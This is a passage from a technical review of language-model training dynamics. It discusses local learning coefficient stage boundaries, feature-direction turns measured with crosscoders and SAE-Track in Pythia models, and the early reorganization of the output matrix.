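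The first four stages appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds. LM5 split further in three of them, but the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. A follow-up, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined. A one-layer version of the model showed the same changes in behaviour at step 900, but this was its second stage boundary. The first was around step 400, where the LLC also turned downwards. Hoogland and colleagues did not closely investigate why.

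A boundary can therefore have no known corresponding change, which makes the matches in the table less convincing than they look. The researchers already knew the boundaries when they searched for changes, and anyone who tries enough measurements will find some that match. Barez and colleagues make the related objection that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. The paper's title describes degeneracy as driving development, but the text leaves establishing a causal connection to future work.

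### Stages in which the LLC falls

The LLC fell during LM3, and it is still unclear why. Hoogland and colleagues' other model, with about 50,000 parameters, gives some idea of what a fall can mean. It was trained on in-context linear regression. Each training sequence consists of pairs (x, y), where y = t·x plus noise and the vector t is new for every sequence, so the model has to estimate t from the earlier pairs to predict the next y.

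By step 1,000 the model had learned to predict zero, the best guess that ignores the earlier pairs. By step 40,000 it had learned to use those pairs. From then until step 320,000, over two further stages, its estimated LLC fell sharply. The model kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. At the same time, many of the weights in its final normalization layer went to zero, until its prediction depended on only a handful of entries in the residual stream. Weights that multiply a zeroed entry no longer affect the output, so they stop counting towards the LLC, which may explain part of the fall.

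All five regression runs had the same five stages. Of the four boundaries between stages, only those at steps 1,000 and 40,000 were clearly visible in the loss, and measures of the loss's curvature revealed only one of the four.

This model is also a rare case where the arrangement of directions changed measurably. Each x has four entries and each y has one, so the embedding can give them five independent directions in the residual stream. In the second half of the stage that ended at step 40,000, the embedding largely stopped using one of these five dimensions and began to encode x and y in the same four. Just after the embedding, the fifth component explained only 2.9% of the variance, compared with roughly 24% for each of the others. Hoogland and colleagues don't report how far any single direction turned. The reorganization started in the middle of a stage and appeared in the LLC curve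 only as a slower rise.

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) found another kind of simplification. They trained a one-layer transformer with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. At first the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Later they divided the numbers between them, and the LLC fell. It also fell in runs without weight decay, so the simplification didn't depend on an explicit penalty on large weights.

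### Why a model may abandon a working solution

Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics from which the LLC comes, describes how such switches happen in Bayesian inference. Given n examples, it favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

n·(loss) + λ·log n,

leaving out smaller terms. A simple solution can therefore win at first and lose later. For example, suppose that one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20, while another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 40. The simple one is ahead until 0.01n exceeds 20·log n, at about 19,800 examples. Around that point, roughly 1,000 further examples are enough to change the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of the simple solution to 99 to 1 against it. Nothing about the data changes suddenly.

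In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for this trade-off in real training. They drew the vector t from a fixed set of M vectors, which gives the model two good solutions. It can learn ridge regression, a general method that works for any t, or memorize the M vectors and work out which one applies. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but storing more vectors should require a more complex model.

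Transformers trained with M up to 128 ended up behaving like memorizers, and those trained with M of 362 or more ended up behaving like ridge regression. When M was between 16 and 128, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, and their loss on new values of t fell and later rose again. The LLC of the fully trained memorizers increased with M. It passed the LLC of ridge regression at about the smallest M for which transformers temporarily approached ridge regression, as the trade-off requires.

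The LLC of the memorizers unexpectedly levelled off above M = 32. The Bayesian argument also implies that models should eventually move away from ridge regression for every finite M, but those with a large M never did. Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and nobody knows how far the comparison holds. Carroll and colleagues based this test on the LLCs of finished models, so it doesn't show whether plateaus in an LLC curve mark the switch. They tracked the switch through the models' outputs on 512 fixed sequences, which do not reveal how any internal direction moved.

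### Splitting up the loss

Instead of replacing the loss, one can take it apart. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, do this with a method called POLCA. They choose a set of perpendicular directions in the space of the model's weights, mostly those along which the loss curves most strongly at successive checkpoints. These are different objects from concept directions, which lie in activation space. If training moves the weights by Δθ, the part of an example's change in loss that comes from movement along the unit vector b is approximately

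(b·g)(b·Δθ) + ½κ(b·Δθ)²,

where g is the gradient of that example's loss and κ is its curvature along b. Summing these contributions over training gives each example a separate loss curve for every b. Examples whose curves have similar shapes may depend on the same skill, so the last step groups them together.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested this on a 9-million-parameter transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the previous column. When they grouped output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups reflected the digit's position but not carrying, and at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. In the purest POLCA group, 97% did. This comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it produces a new set of groups for every weight direction and so has more chances to find a pure one. A simpler method that splits the loss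 by individual weights produced a group with 79%.

The average loss was flat after step 1,000, yet 36% of the POLCA groups had what the paper calls a hidden breakthrough after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. That percentage is weak evidence that the changes were sudden, because the paper defines a breakthrough as the step at which a curve accelerates most, and every curve has such a step, however smooth it is. The plotted curves are better evidence, since some change abruptly while the ordinary loss of the same examples stays smooth. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of 26 weight directions had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as tokens that follow punctuation. The method needs closely spaced checkpoints and computationally intensive curvature calculations, and Kangaslahti and colleagues applied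 it only to small models.

### Structure before capability

A single drop in the loss can also contain more than one transition. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* tracks how BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words, learns syntax during training. The paper measures how accurately the attention heads pick out the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as the noun that an adjective modifies. It also measures how often the model rates a grammatical sentence as more likely than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

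The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of this drop, then levelled off while the loss kept falling. Grammatical accuracy began to rise suddenly only after attention had levelled off. Training with a penalty on syntactic attention prevented both rises, which is causal evidence that the grammatical capability depends on the attention structure. A test of behaviour would therefore have dated the start of the internal change too late.

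The paper also measured the intrinsic dimension of the model's representations, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. This dimension declined for most of training but rose abruptly between the onset of syntactic attention and the onset of grammatical accuracy. The geometry of the representations therefore changed during the transition. But intrinsic dimension depends only on distances between activations, so it doesn't determine which way any concept direction points.

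### What a boundary implies for concept directions

The loss, the LLC and the attention patterns can all stay constant while nearly every concept direction in the model turns. If the residual stream rotates, and every matrix that writes to it or reads from it rotates to match, the outputs, attention patterns and loss stay the same for every input. The LLC also stays the same, because this rotation preserves distances in weight space, so the region of low loss around the new weights has the same shape and volume as before. The LLC estimator samples weights according to their loss and their distance from w*, so on average it also gives the same value.

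Standard layer normalization subtracts the average of an activation's entries, which removes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), so R has to leave that vector in place. Dividing the activation by its length adds no further condition, since rotation doesn't change lengths. The layer then multiplies each entry by a separate learned gain. If the gains are all equal, the argument still holds. If they are unequal but none is zero, adjusting the next matrix compensates for them. That adjustment stretches distances in weight space, so the estimated LLC may shift a little even though the LLC itself doesn't. Gains of zero, like those in the late regression model, make the computation depend on particular entries of the residual stream, and most rotations would require making those gains nonzero again.

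Whether training produces such rotations depends partly on the optimizer. The loss doesn't change under a shared rotation, so its gradient has no component in that direction, and small steps of plain gradient descent don't push the model towards one. Adam breaks this symmetry because it rescales each weight's update separately. In the extreme case, it keeps only the signs, so if the downhill direction for two weights is (3, 1), Adam moves them by (1, 1). If the coordinates are rotated by 45°, the downhill direction becomes (1.4, 2.8), but Adam still moves by (1, 1). That step is (1.4, 0) in the original coordinates, so the same network with rotated weights would train differently. An Adam step can therefore include some shared rotation, although this argument doesn't establish how much. The shared rotation in Pythia-70m shows that the total can be large over a long stretch of training, but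 much else in that model changed over the same period.

POLCA's weight directions stay fixed while the network rotates, so it could attribute a decrease in loss to one direction and an offsetting increase to another even though no example's loss had changed.

*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) describes another kind of change that leaves the loss the same and doesn't require adjusting the final layer. If a model's prediction is Wh, where h is its last hidden state, any part of h that W maps to zero can change without affecting the loss. This matters most for classifiers with few outputs. In a language model, W usually has far more rows than h has entries, so it normally maps no direction exactly to zero.

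The local learning coefficient (LLC) can also change while a concept's direction stays in place. When a gain in the final normalization layer goes to zero, the weights that multiply that entry no longer affect the output, and the LLC can fall. The residual stream before that layer is unchanged, so any probe attached there scores the same. The LLC is also one number for the whole model, so a new circuit can raise it by several units while writing only to parts of the residual stream that are perpendicular to the concept's direction.

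An LLC boundary is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for a turn, so refitting probes only at these boundaries could miss some turns and lead to unnecessary refits. Boundaries and turns could still often coincide. No published study appears to have compared LLC boundaries with the angles of probe directions in the same training run. The comparison would require closely spaced checkpoints, an estimate of the common rotation between them, and a check on whether directions move faster in the middle of a stage than at its edges. The 3-million-parameter language model would be small enough for this.

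## The early turn of feature directions in language model pretraining

The most direct evidence for a sudden turn comes from *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, which used crosscoders to follow tens of thousands of features through the pretraining of two Pythia models. In the smaller model, features that emerge during training have directions after about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, that are nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. Other measurements on the same model family look much more gradual. The disagreement comes partly from the methods and partly because an angle alone can't show whether these features changed direction at about step 1,000 or didn't exist until then.

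### One dictionary for 32 checkpoints

The crosscoders read one middle layer of Pythia-160M or Pythia-6.9B at 32 of the 154 checkpoints: all 20 before step 10,000, and 12 spread over the rest of training. Let a_t(x) be the activation at checkpoint t on token x. The crosscoder computes the shared feature activations as

f(x) = σ( E₁·a₁(x) + E₂·a₂(x) + … + b ),

and rebuilds the activation at checkpoint t as

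â_t(x) = c_t + f₁(x)·v₁(t) + f₂(x)·v₂(t) + …

Here E_t is an encoder matrix for checkpoint t, σ sets weak activations to zero, b and c_t are constant vectors, and v_i(t) is the vector of feature i at checkpoint t. Training minimizes the sum over checkpoints of

‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ·[ Ω( f₁(x)·‖v₁(t)‖ ) + Ω( f₂(x)·‖v₂(t)‖ ) + … ],

where Ω increases with its input and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in this objective compares neighbouring checkpoints, so it doesn't favour smooth trajectories.

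Because of the penalty, the decoder norm ‖v_i(t)‖ works as a measure of a feature's presence. If a feature helps to rebuild the activations at step 5,000 but not at step 64, a long vector at step 64 would add both error and penalty, so training shrinks it. To check this measure, the researchers fitted separate probes that predict, from one checkpoint's activations, whether a feature is active. The probes' error fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87, so even a refitted probe usually has trouble finding a feature whose vector is short.

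The crosscoder multiplies a feature's activation by the feature's norm at each checkpoint and compares the result with a threshold. This keeps features from dying permanently at some checkpoints, but it leaves absent features with a small positive norm. Every feature therefore has a vector at every checkpoint, and one can compute the angle between its vectors at any two checkpoints, even if the feature was absent at one or both.

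### Nearly perpendicular directions

The features fall into two main groups. *Initialization features* are present in the untrained network and mostly respond to individual tokens. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline slowly. The norms of *emergent features* start close to zero, begin to grow around step 1,000, and peak at various times after that.

The paper measures how much feature directions turn, using the emergent features of a 98,304-feature crosscoder on layer 6 of Pythia-160M. It projects each feature's vector at one checkpoint onto its vector at another and averages over features. Vectors from before step 1,000 are nearly perpendicular to vectors from after it. The directions then keep rotating, but more slowly, and at the end of training they still have a notable cosine similarity with the directions just after step 1,000.

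Feature directions turn much more slowly after the early turn. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so a turn "around step 1,000" could lie anywhere between steps 512 and 2,000. A 90° turn over that interval averages 0.06° per step. The paper gives no number for the later similarity, but even if the cosine between step 2,000 and the final checkpoint were only 0.3, the net turn would be 73° over 141,000 steps. That is about 0.0005° per step, more than a hundred times slower.

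A turn, however, is faster than the change both before and after it. The comparison with the earlier change is missing here because the vectors have almost no length before step 1,000.

The evidence on angles is also narrower than the evidence on norms, because the paper reports angles for only one model at one layer. The same rise in norms around step 1,000 appears in two more Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds, a GPT-2 run, crosscoders fitted to a different text collection, and a crosscoder fitted to only 16 checkpoints. For Pythia-6.9B, the paper shows that features emerge at about the same step, but it does not show that their directions turn.

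Emergent features mostly persist once they appear. The paper counts a feature as alive at a checkpoint if its norm exceeds 0.3, and finds that most emergent features are alive at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and stayed alive to the end would reach only 66% (21 of 32), because eleven of the checkpoints come before step 1,000.

### Abrupt and gradual emergence

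The time from a feature's first appearance to its peak varies considerably, and the crosscoder contains some features that form slowly and others that appear abruptly. Because emergent features do not all rise together at step 1,000, it is hard to treat the event as a single transition.

Some of the abruptness may come from the crosscoder itself. Three features in Pythia-160M respond to long stretches of repeated text. Each exists for one continuous period with a sharp start and end, and the periods don't overlap. But their vectors are similar, and almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 has exactly one of them. The number of such features also grows with the size of the dictionary. Most likely, the model has one feature whose activation pattern changes gradually, and a large dictionary records the change as a series of replacements. The paper describes such cases as rare and finds them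 mainly among features active on many tokens.

The order in which features appear makes sense. In Pythia-6.9B, the paper used simple rules to pick out features of known types. *Previous-token features*, which respond to whatever follows a particular token, arise between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. *Induction features* respond when a token recurs and its earlier continuation is about to recur too. Both these and features that respond to a particular kind of context appear later and over a much wider range, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. All these features come from a single layer, and the attention heads that help produce them may form earlier.

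More complex features also tend to peak later, but the relationship is weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features in Pythia-160M from 1 to 5, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked.

### Word statistics first

According to the paper, a model learns word statistics in the first 1,000 steps, when the loss falls fastest but few new features form. The paper compares the model's predictions with how often each token occurs in the text and how often it follows each other token. In both Pythia models, the predictions approach these frequencies very early. By then, the training loss is close to the lowest value reachable from those frequencies alone. The paper therefore divides pretraining into a *statistical learning phase* and a *feature learning phase*. Hoogland and colleagues' small language model went through a similar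 first stage.

A second measurement concerns how much room the features take up. The paper computes the dimensionality of feature i at a checkpoint as

D_i = ‖v_i‖² / [ (v̂_i·v₁)² + (v̂_i·v₂)² + … ],

where v̂_i is v_i scaled to length 1. A feature perpendicular to all others has D_i = 1, while two features with the same vector have ½ each. The total over all features first falls and then rises around the turning point, and in Pythia-160M it ends at about 70% of the available 768 dimensions. On the paper's interpretation, the initialization features get compressed to make room for the emergent ones.

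This would be a real displacement of old directions, like the square that becomes a pentagon in the toy model of superposition. But the total can also change without the old directions moving. A feature with a tiny norm adds almost nothing to the total, so the total will tend to rise as new features grow and fall as old ones fade. Establishing displacement would require the angles of the initialization features, and the paper reports angles only for emergent ones.

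Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found a related sequence in the overall shape of the activations. They ran 15,000 text sequences through checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 and measured how the variance of the last layer's activations was distributed. If p_i is the share of the variance along the i-th principal axis, the effective rank is

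exp( −p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … ).

Three axes with equal shares give an effective rank of 3. If the shares are 90%, 5% and 5%, it is 1.5.

In both model families, the effective rank collapses while the learning rate is rising, then grows two- to threefold, and later declines again as variance concentrates along the main axes. The apparent turn happens in the same early period as the end of the learning rate's rise and a reorganization of the readout. While the effective rank grows, the models' predictions increasingly match those of a program that looks up the longest matching phrase in the training data. This fits the earlier account if models first learn the frequencies of single tokens and pairs, then those of longer phrases.

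Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a linear model with a softmax output, but only when some tokens were much more common than others and the model had fewer dimensions than tokens. Common tokens separate before rare ones, and directions that already carry a lot of variance gain more of it. The same growth in proportion to size produced sudden turns in the linear networks discussed earlier.

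Yet neither the effective rank nor the intrinsic dimension of BERT's representations shows where any direction points. In the example above, the rank can rise from 1.5 to 3 because the two small axes grow, without any axis changing direction. The main axes also don't necessarily hold the useful information. When Li and colleagues kept only the top ten axes of Pythia-1B's activations, its accuracy on science questions fell from 0.838 to 0.225, but removing the top axes instead made little difference.

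### The gradual picture from SAE-Track

Using SAE-Track, Xu and colleagues instead report that most features form gradually and that most directions drift substantially over training. Their main results come from an early layer of Pythia-410M, and they repeated the analysis on two other Pythia models and two GPT-2 models.

To measure how far each feature has formed, they take the 25 tokens that activate it most strongly at the end of training, each in its original context. At every checkpoint, they compute the average cosine similarity between the model's activations on those tokens and subtract the average for random tokens. The result is high if the model already groups the 25 tokens together.

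Features for a single token score high from the start, because the same token has the same embedding everywhere. Features for broader concepts start low, rise and then level off, and for most features the curve is smooth. On this basis, Xu and colleagues divide training into an initialization and warmup phase, an emergent phase, and a convergent phase. Their examples of the emergent phase come from steps 5,000 to 11,000, well after the turning point in the crosscoder study.

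The measure of drift is the cosine similarity between a feature's direction at each checkpoint and its final direction. The similarity is low or stable at first, then rises rapidly, then levels off at a high value. So "gradual" describes how features form better than it describes how their directions move.

Xu and colleagues call a feature "formed" once the texts that activate it most strongly have an interpretation that stays the same until the end of training. The most surprising result is that the directions of formed features keep moving noticeably. The paper shows this in plots but doesn't report by how many degrees they move.

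Xu and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and suggest that features keep changing position as the whole set settles. A shared rotation, like the one in Pythia-70m, would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the drift, because it changes directions without changing which texts activate each feature. SAE-Track doesn't separate shared from individual movement, so its drift results don't show how much of each occurred.

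### Why the accounts differ

Gradual feature formation is not evidence against a sudden turn in feature directions. The SAE-Track measure of formation depends only on the angles between activations at the same checkpoint, and rotating all the activations together preserves these angles. If such a rotation suddenly turned every direction in the model by 60°, the formation curves would stay smooth.

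The two studies also use "form" for different events. In the crosscoder study, a feature begins to form when its decoder norm starts to rise, whereas in SAE-Track it has formed once its meaning is stable. The same feature could start growing at step 1,000 and reach a stable meaning at step 8,000, so the two results would be compatible.

The way SAE-Track trains its dictionaries may distort the drift results. Each dictionary starts as a copy of the previous one, and most then train on only 15 million tokens, compared with 300 million for the first. That may be too little training for a direction to move as far as it should between two checkpoints, which would spread a sharp turn over several checkpoints and make it look smoother than it was. The formation measure is largely unaffected when applied to the model's own activations, because it uses a dictionary only to choose the 25 tokens.

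Xu and colleagues tested for an artefact by running the procedure backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first, and got similar curves. This addresses their worry that features learned early would leave no room in the dictionary for later ones. But in the reversed run each dictionary still starts as a copy of its neighbour, so the test does little to rule out smoothing.

Another difficulty is that a feature in SAE-Track keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next but may come to represent something else. Xu and colleagues describe features that respond to one token at first and to another later. One feature for the word "firm" was initially active on both the adjective and the noun for a company, and by the end mostly on the noun. When such a feature's direction moves, part of the movement reflects a change in what it represents. A crosscoder's shared activations avoid this problem,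 but they sometimes split a gradually changing feature into several.

At the earliest checkpoints of one small GPT-2 model, nearly all activations briefly became almost parallel, with cosine similarities close to 1. In that state, a dictionary can barely separate features, and SAE-Track became unstable. Xu and colleagues saw a severe collapse in only one of their models, but it is a reason to distrust any angle that involves such a checkpoint.

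### Birth or rotation

The largest uncertainty about the crosscoder result is what it means for an emergent feature to have turned, since its norm is close to zero before step 1,000. This uncertainty doesn't depend on SAE-Track.

Consider how the crosscoder chooses its vector. With one feature, no penalty and centred activations, the best vector at checkpoint t is

v(t) = average of f(x)·a_t(x) / average of f(x)²,

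which is the mean activation on the feature's tokens, weighted by how strongly the feature is active. If the early model treats these tokens like any others, the mean is close to zero. What is left is sampling error, plus anything the tokens happen to have in common, such as a few frequent words. The angle between this remainder and the later direction is then likely to be close to 90°, because that is the usual angle between unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions.

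A feature can appear to turn when only its length changes. Suppose that a feature grows without changing direction, and that its fitted vector also contains a remainder of length 0.05 at right angles to it. When the feature's length is 0.01, the fitted vector lies 79° from the true direction. When its length is 0.5, the angle is only 6°. A plot of these angles would show a turn of more than 70°.

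The paper uses the threshold of 0.3 to exclude near-zero norms when computing lifetimes, but it describes no such filter for the angles. It also doesn't specify whether the vectors were scaled to length 1 before projection. If they weren't, the projection of a very short vector would be close to zero at any angle.

If the early vectors agreed with one another, that would not help much either. The crosscoder starts the vectors for all 32 checkpoints from the same random values, so remainders at different early checkpoints may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the language model.

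On this evidence, birth is the better explanation for most emergent features. The probe check also supports it, because when a vector is short, a refitted probe usually can't decode the concept well. The paper's phrase "directional turning point" is stronger than the measurement can support.

This does not mean that concept directions stay still around step 1,000. A labelled concept usually involves many features. Its difference of class means is approximately

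d(t) = Δ₁·v₁(t) + Δ₂·v₂(t) + …,

where Δ_i is the difference in feature i's average activation between the two classes. When new features appear with a nonzero Δ_i, d(t) turns even if no individual feature does. This is turning by addition, and it can be just as sudden.

Subject-verb agreement illustrates how such a change might unfold. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", Pythia-160M has to match the verb to "teachers" rather than "desk". The crosscoder study estimated how much each feature contributes to the correct verb at each checkpoint. Features for plural nouns appear first, and features that mark the intervening phrase or its end appear later. Three of these later features are each the largest contributor at different points in training. A direction fitted to whether the model predicts a plural verb could therefore turn several times as its components change, but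 the study didn't measure such a direction.

### Features that exist on both sides

Testing whether existing features rotate requires features that are clearly present both before and after step 1,000. *Crosscoding Through Time* suggests that some exist. It identifies checkpoints by training tokens, and Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens are steps 64, 512 and 2,000. The last two lie on either side of the apparent turn.

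To find which features of Pythia-1B matter for subject-verb agreement, the study estimates how much setting each feature to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. It then divides the size of that effect at each checkpoint by the total over the checkpoints, which gives each checkpoint's share. A feature with shares of 1, 0 and 0 matters only at the first of three checkpoints, and a feature with equal shares matters equally at all three.

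Some features matter on both sides of the turn. A feature for the ending "-ists", as in "capitalists", has shares of 0.45 at step 512, 0.41 at step 2,000 and 0.14 at the end of training. A feature for the ending "-ans" has shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at the same three points. The 100 features with the largest effects overlap substantially between steps 512 and 2,000. In a separate comparison of steps 64 and 512, features for the irregular plurals "men" and "people" matter about equally at both steps.

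This makes the division between word statistics and features less sharp. Useful features exist before step 1,000, but they are mostly simple ones, tied to particular tokens or word endings. By step 2,000 the model also has features for broader classes, such as plural nouns for people. Its accuracy on agreement rises from near chance at step 64 to above 90% at step 2,000. Features continue to appear and disappear after that, although accuracy barely changes.

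The study also found that a feature's relative decoder norm is a weaker guide to its importance early in training, when it matters most to know whether a feature exists. For the ten most important features in each agreement test, it removed each feature, compared the damage at two checkpoints, and checked how well the relative decoder norm matched this comparison. The average rank correlation was 0.87 between steps 512 and 2,000 but 0.71 between steps 64 and 512, where one of the four tests gave only 0.32.

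*Crosscoding Through Time* bases its analysis on norms and causal effects, not angles, but computing the angles from its crosscoders would take little extra work. If the "-ists" feature had nearly perpendicular vectors at steps 512 and 2,000, the feature's emergence could not explain the change in direction.

### A comparison that would separate them

A labelled concept allows a stronger test, because the difference between two class means doesn't depend on any dictionary. For example, one can compare the direction between singular and plural nouns at steps 512 and 2,000. At step 512, a probe might succeed only by fitting individual words, so it helps to fit the direction on some nouns and test it on others. If the direction separates the unseen nouns, one can track it to step 2,000; otherwise, the model doesn't yet have a general direction for number that could rotate.

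| What happened between the two steps | Separation of unseen nouns at step 512 | Class difference along the old direction at step 2,000 | Angle after correcting for a common rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | None | No old direction to test | No angle to measure |
| Rotation of this concept alone | Clear | Shrinks | Stays large |
| Common rotation | Clear | Shrinks | Nearly disappears |
| Addition of a new component | Clear | Remains | Stays large |

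The angle also has to exceed the fitting noise at a single checkpoint. The same procedure works for crosscoder features that have a substantial norm at both steps. Initialization features are obvious candidates, and fitting crosscoders from different random seeds would give the noise level.

The GPT-2 models trained by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models are much better suited than Pythia to dating the change. They have a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 2,000, which gives 29 between steps 512 and 2,000, where Pythia has only one. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* reports that OLMo and BLOOM lack sufficiently early checkpoints. Emergent features also begin to grow around step 1,000 in the GPT-2 models, so testing them could show whether existing directions turn at that point and, if so, whether the turn takes 50 steps or 1,000.

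## The output matrix reorganizes in the same period

The evidence for an early turn has so far come from a middle layer. A language model also has a set of directions at its very end. The readout, or unembedding matrix, has one row for every token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its row w with the final hidden state h, the residual stream after the last normalization. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model ranks "are" above "is" when

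h·(w_are − w_is) > 0.

The model contains a linear probe for subject number, with direction w_are − w_is and a threshold of zero. This direction also changes during training.

When a score changes between two checkpoints, the change is

Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw,

that is, a part from the hidden state, a part from the readout, and a part from the two changing together. Suppose that h and w both grow from 0.1 to 1 along the same direction. The score rises from 0.01 to 1. The hidden state's change contributes 0.09, the readout's change contributes 0.09, and their product contributes 0.81. The same multiplication produced the plateau in the two-weight network, and here too the output alone can't show which factor grew.

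### Following the rows through training

He et al. track the output matrix with a crosscoder fitted to weights instead of activations. They take each token's row at 32 checkpoints, subtract the checkpoint's average row, and rescale. The crosscoder is otherwise built like the one in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. Because its inputs are token rows, it needs no text and covers the whole vocabulary. Each feature stands for a group of tokens whose rows share a component.

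To find out when the readout changes most, He and colleagues compute six measures between neighbouring checkpoints:

- how much the features' norms change
- how much their activation rates change
- how far their directions rotate
- how much their cosine with their final direction changes
- how much the set of strongest features changes
- how many features reach their peak norm

They add up each measure over windows in which the step count roughly triples, rescale the totals to run from 0 to 1, and take the geometric mean. One measure near zero pulls this *reorganization score* close to zero, so the score is high only when all six measures are high in the same window.

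Six uneven curves will sometimes peak together by chance. The test for this shifts each curve along the training axis by its own random amount, wrapping the end around to the beginning. This preserves each curve's shape but removes any real alignment between the curves. With 200 rounds of shifting, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

| Model | Window that stands out most (steps) | p | Same window when features are resampled |
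|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 512–1,621 | 0.005 | 370 of 400 |
| Pythia-1B | 512–1,621 | 0.005 | 283 of 400 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 512–1,621 | 0.04 | 222 of 400 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9,000–28,000 | 0.12 | 399 of 400 |

The Pythia window runs from 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. Twenty of the 21 crosscoders fitted to Pythia readouts select it. In OLMo-2-7B, about one in eight random shifts does as well as the real data, so the peak there could be a coincidence.

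The Pythia result is weaker than the three matching windows suggest. The three models share their data order and learning-rate warmup, and the p-values don't appear to correct for choosing the best of many windows. The score also uses a logarithmic time axis. The window from step 512 covers 1,109 steps, but a window of equal logarithmic width from step 128 covers only 279, so the same total change would be about four times as fast per step in the earlier window. The readout may therefore have changed fastest per step before step 512. This fits a measurement made without a crosscoder, in which the readout's ten main axes move most between steps 128 and 256 in the two smaller models, and between 256 and 512 in the largest.

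Rotation is only one of the six measures behind the window, so the window alone doesn't show that directions turned. Much of the change around it is decay in feature norms. In Pythia-160M, features that peak by step 128 still average at least 98% of their peak norm at step 256, but only 29% by step 3,000. In Pythia-6.9B, 98% of features persist throughout.

Raw weights show that the output matrix changes early in training. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared the input and output matrices of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. After 20,000 steps, the output rows had an average cosine of 0.56 with their starting values (about 56°), against 0.87 (about 30°) for the input rows. In Pythia-1B, the cosine between output rows at consecutive checkpoints was as low as 0.78 early on. They attribute the output matrix's larger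 change to its direct connection to the loss. When they trained a model that uses one matrix for both input and output, about 70% of the gradient signal in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. Each comparison uses a single run, and since the rows start out random, part of these angles comes from learned structure outgrowing the initial noise.

Papadimitriou (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, found that the input and output embeddings of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B quickly come to reflect word meaning and syntax. Frequent words and function words settle first, while rare words keep traces of their random starting values. He et al. fitted probes to the readout rows of Pythia-160M for 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. All 35 categories became decodable by step 1,000, and 34 still did when variants such as "dog"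 and "Dog" were kept in the same half of the data.

### Available before it is expressed

He and colleagues call information *available* when a linear probe can decode it from the final hidden state, and *natively expressed* when the model's own readout ranks the right answer above the wrong one. They tested both on 320 prompts like "The keys to the cabinet". The probe reads the state at the last word, so it can succeed only if information about the subject has reached that position. It must also work on nouns that were not used to fit it.

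In Pythia-6.9B, the probe is near its ceiling by step 512, while the model's output is still at chance. A simpler, single-direction probe scores 0.93 at that step, up from 0.60 before training. In Pythia-1B, the simpler probe scores 0.97 at step 512, when the output scores 0.50. Probes fitted to the prompt's words alone, or to random numbers, stay near chance. The model's output has improved by the next checkpoint, step 1,000, so it could lag the probe by anything up to several hundred steps.

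This answers one question the crosscoder results left open. A direction for subject number that generalizes to unseen nouns exists at step 512, at least in the last layer, so the apparent turn around step 1,000 can't be the concept's first appearance. It could still be a rotation, because He and colleagues don't report the angle between the probe's directions at different checkpoints.

The output fails even though the hidden states contain the information. Their explanation is that the hidden states for singular and plural subjects differ along a direction that w_are − w_is does not yet point in. But a constant offset, which can also break a frozen probe, would give the same score. Every early hidden state may produce a higher logit for "is", perhaps because it is the more common word, even if the two directions are already partly aligned. The AUROC of the model's margins would distinguish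 the two explanations.

He and colleagues tested whether the hidden states were already adequate and only the readout had to change. They used *readout swaps*, which score one checkpoint's hidden states with another checkpoint's readout. With Pythia-6.9B's hidden states from step 512, even the best of the other intermediate readouts stayed at chance on agreement. Changing the readout to any of these was therefore not enough, so the later gain must have needed a change in the hidden states too. In the three-part sum above, a swap captures only h·Δw, which can be small even when the total change is large.

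The gap also depends on the task. The probe and the output improve together when the task is to choose between "himself" and "herself". When the task is to identify who receives an object in a story about two people, a probe already scores about 0.93 on the untrained network, so its early lead is not evidence of learning. For sentence openings such as "The author that admires the senators", Pythia-6.9B's output reaches only 0.75 by the end of training, although the probe is perfect.

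Still, the agreement result shows that a sudden gain in output need not mean a concept has just formed. The concept's direction may already exist, and the output may improve because the direction, the readout or both move into alignment. He et al. point out that induction heads form in large models at a similar stage of training, so the same ambiguity affects attempts to date concepts in those models from their outputs.

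### Old states, new readout

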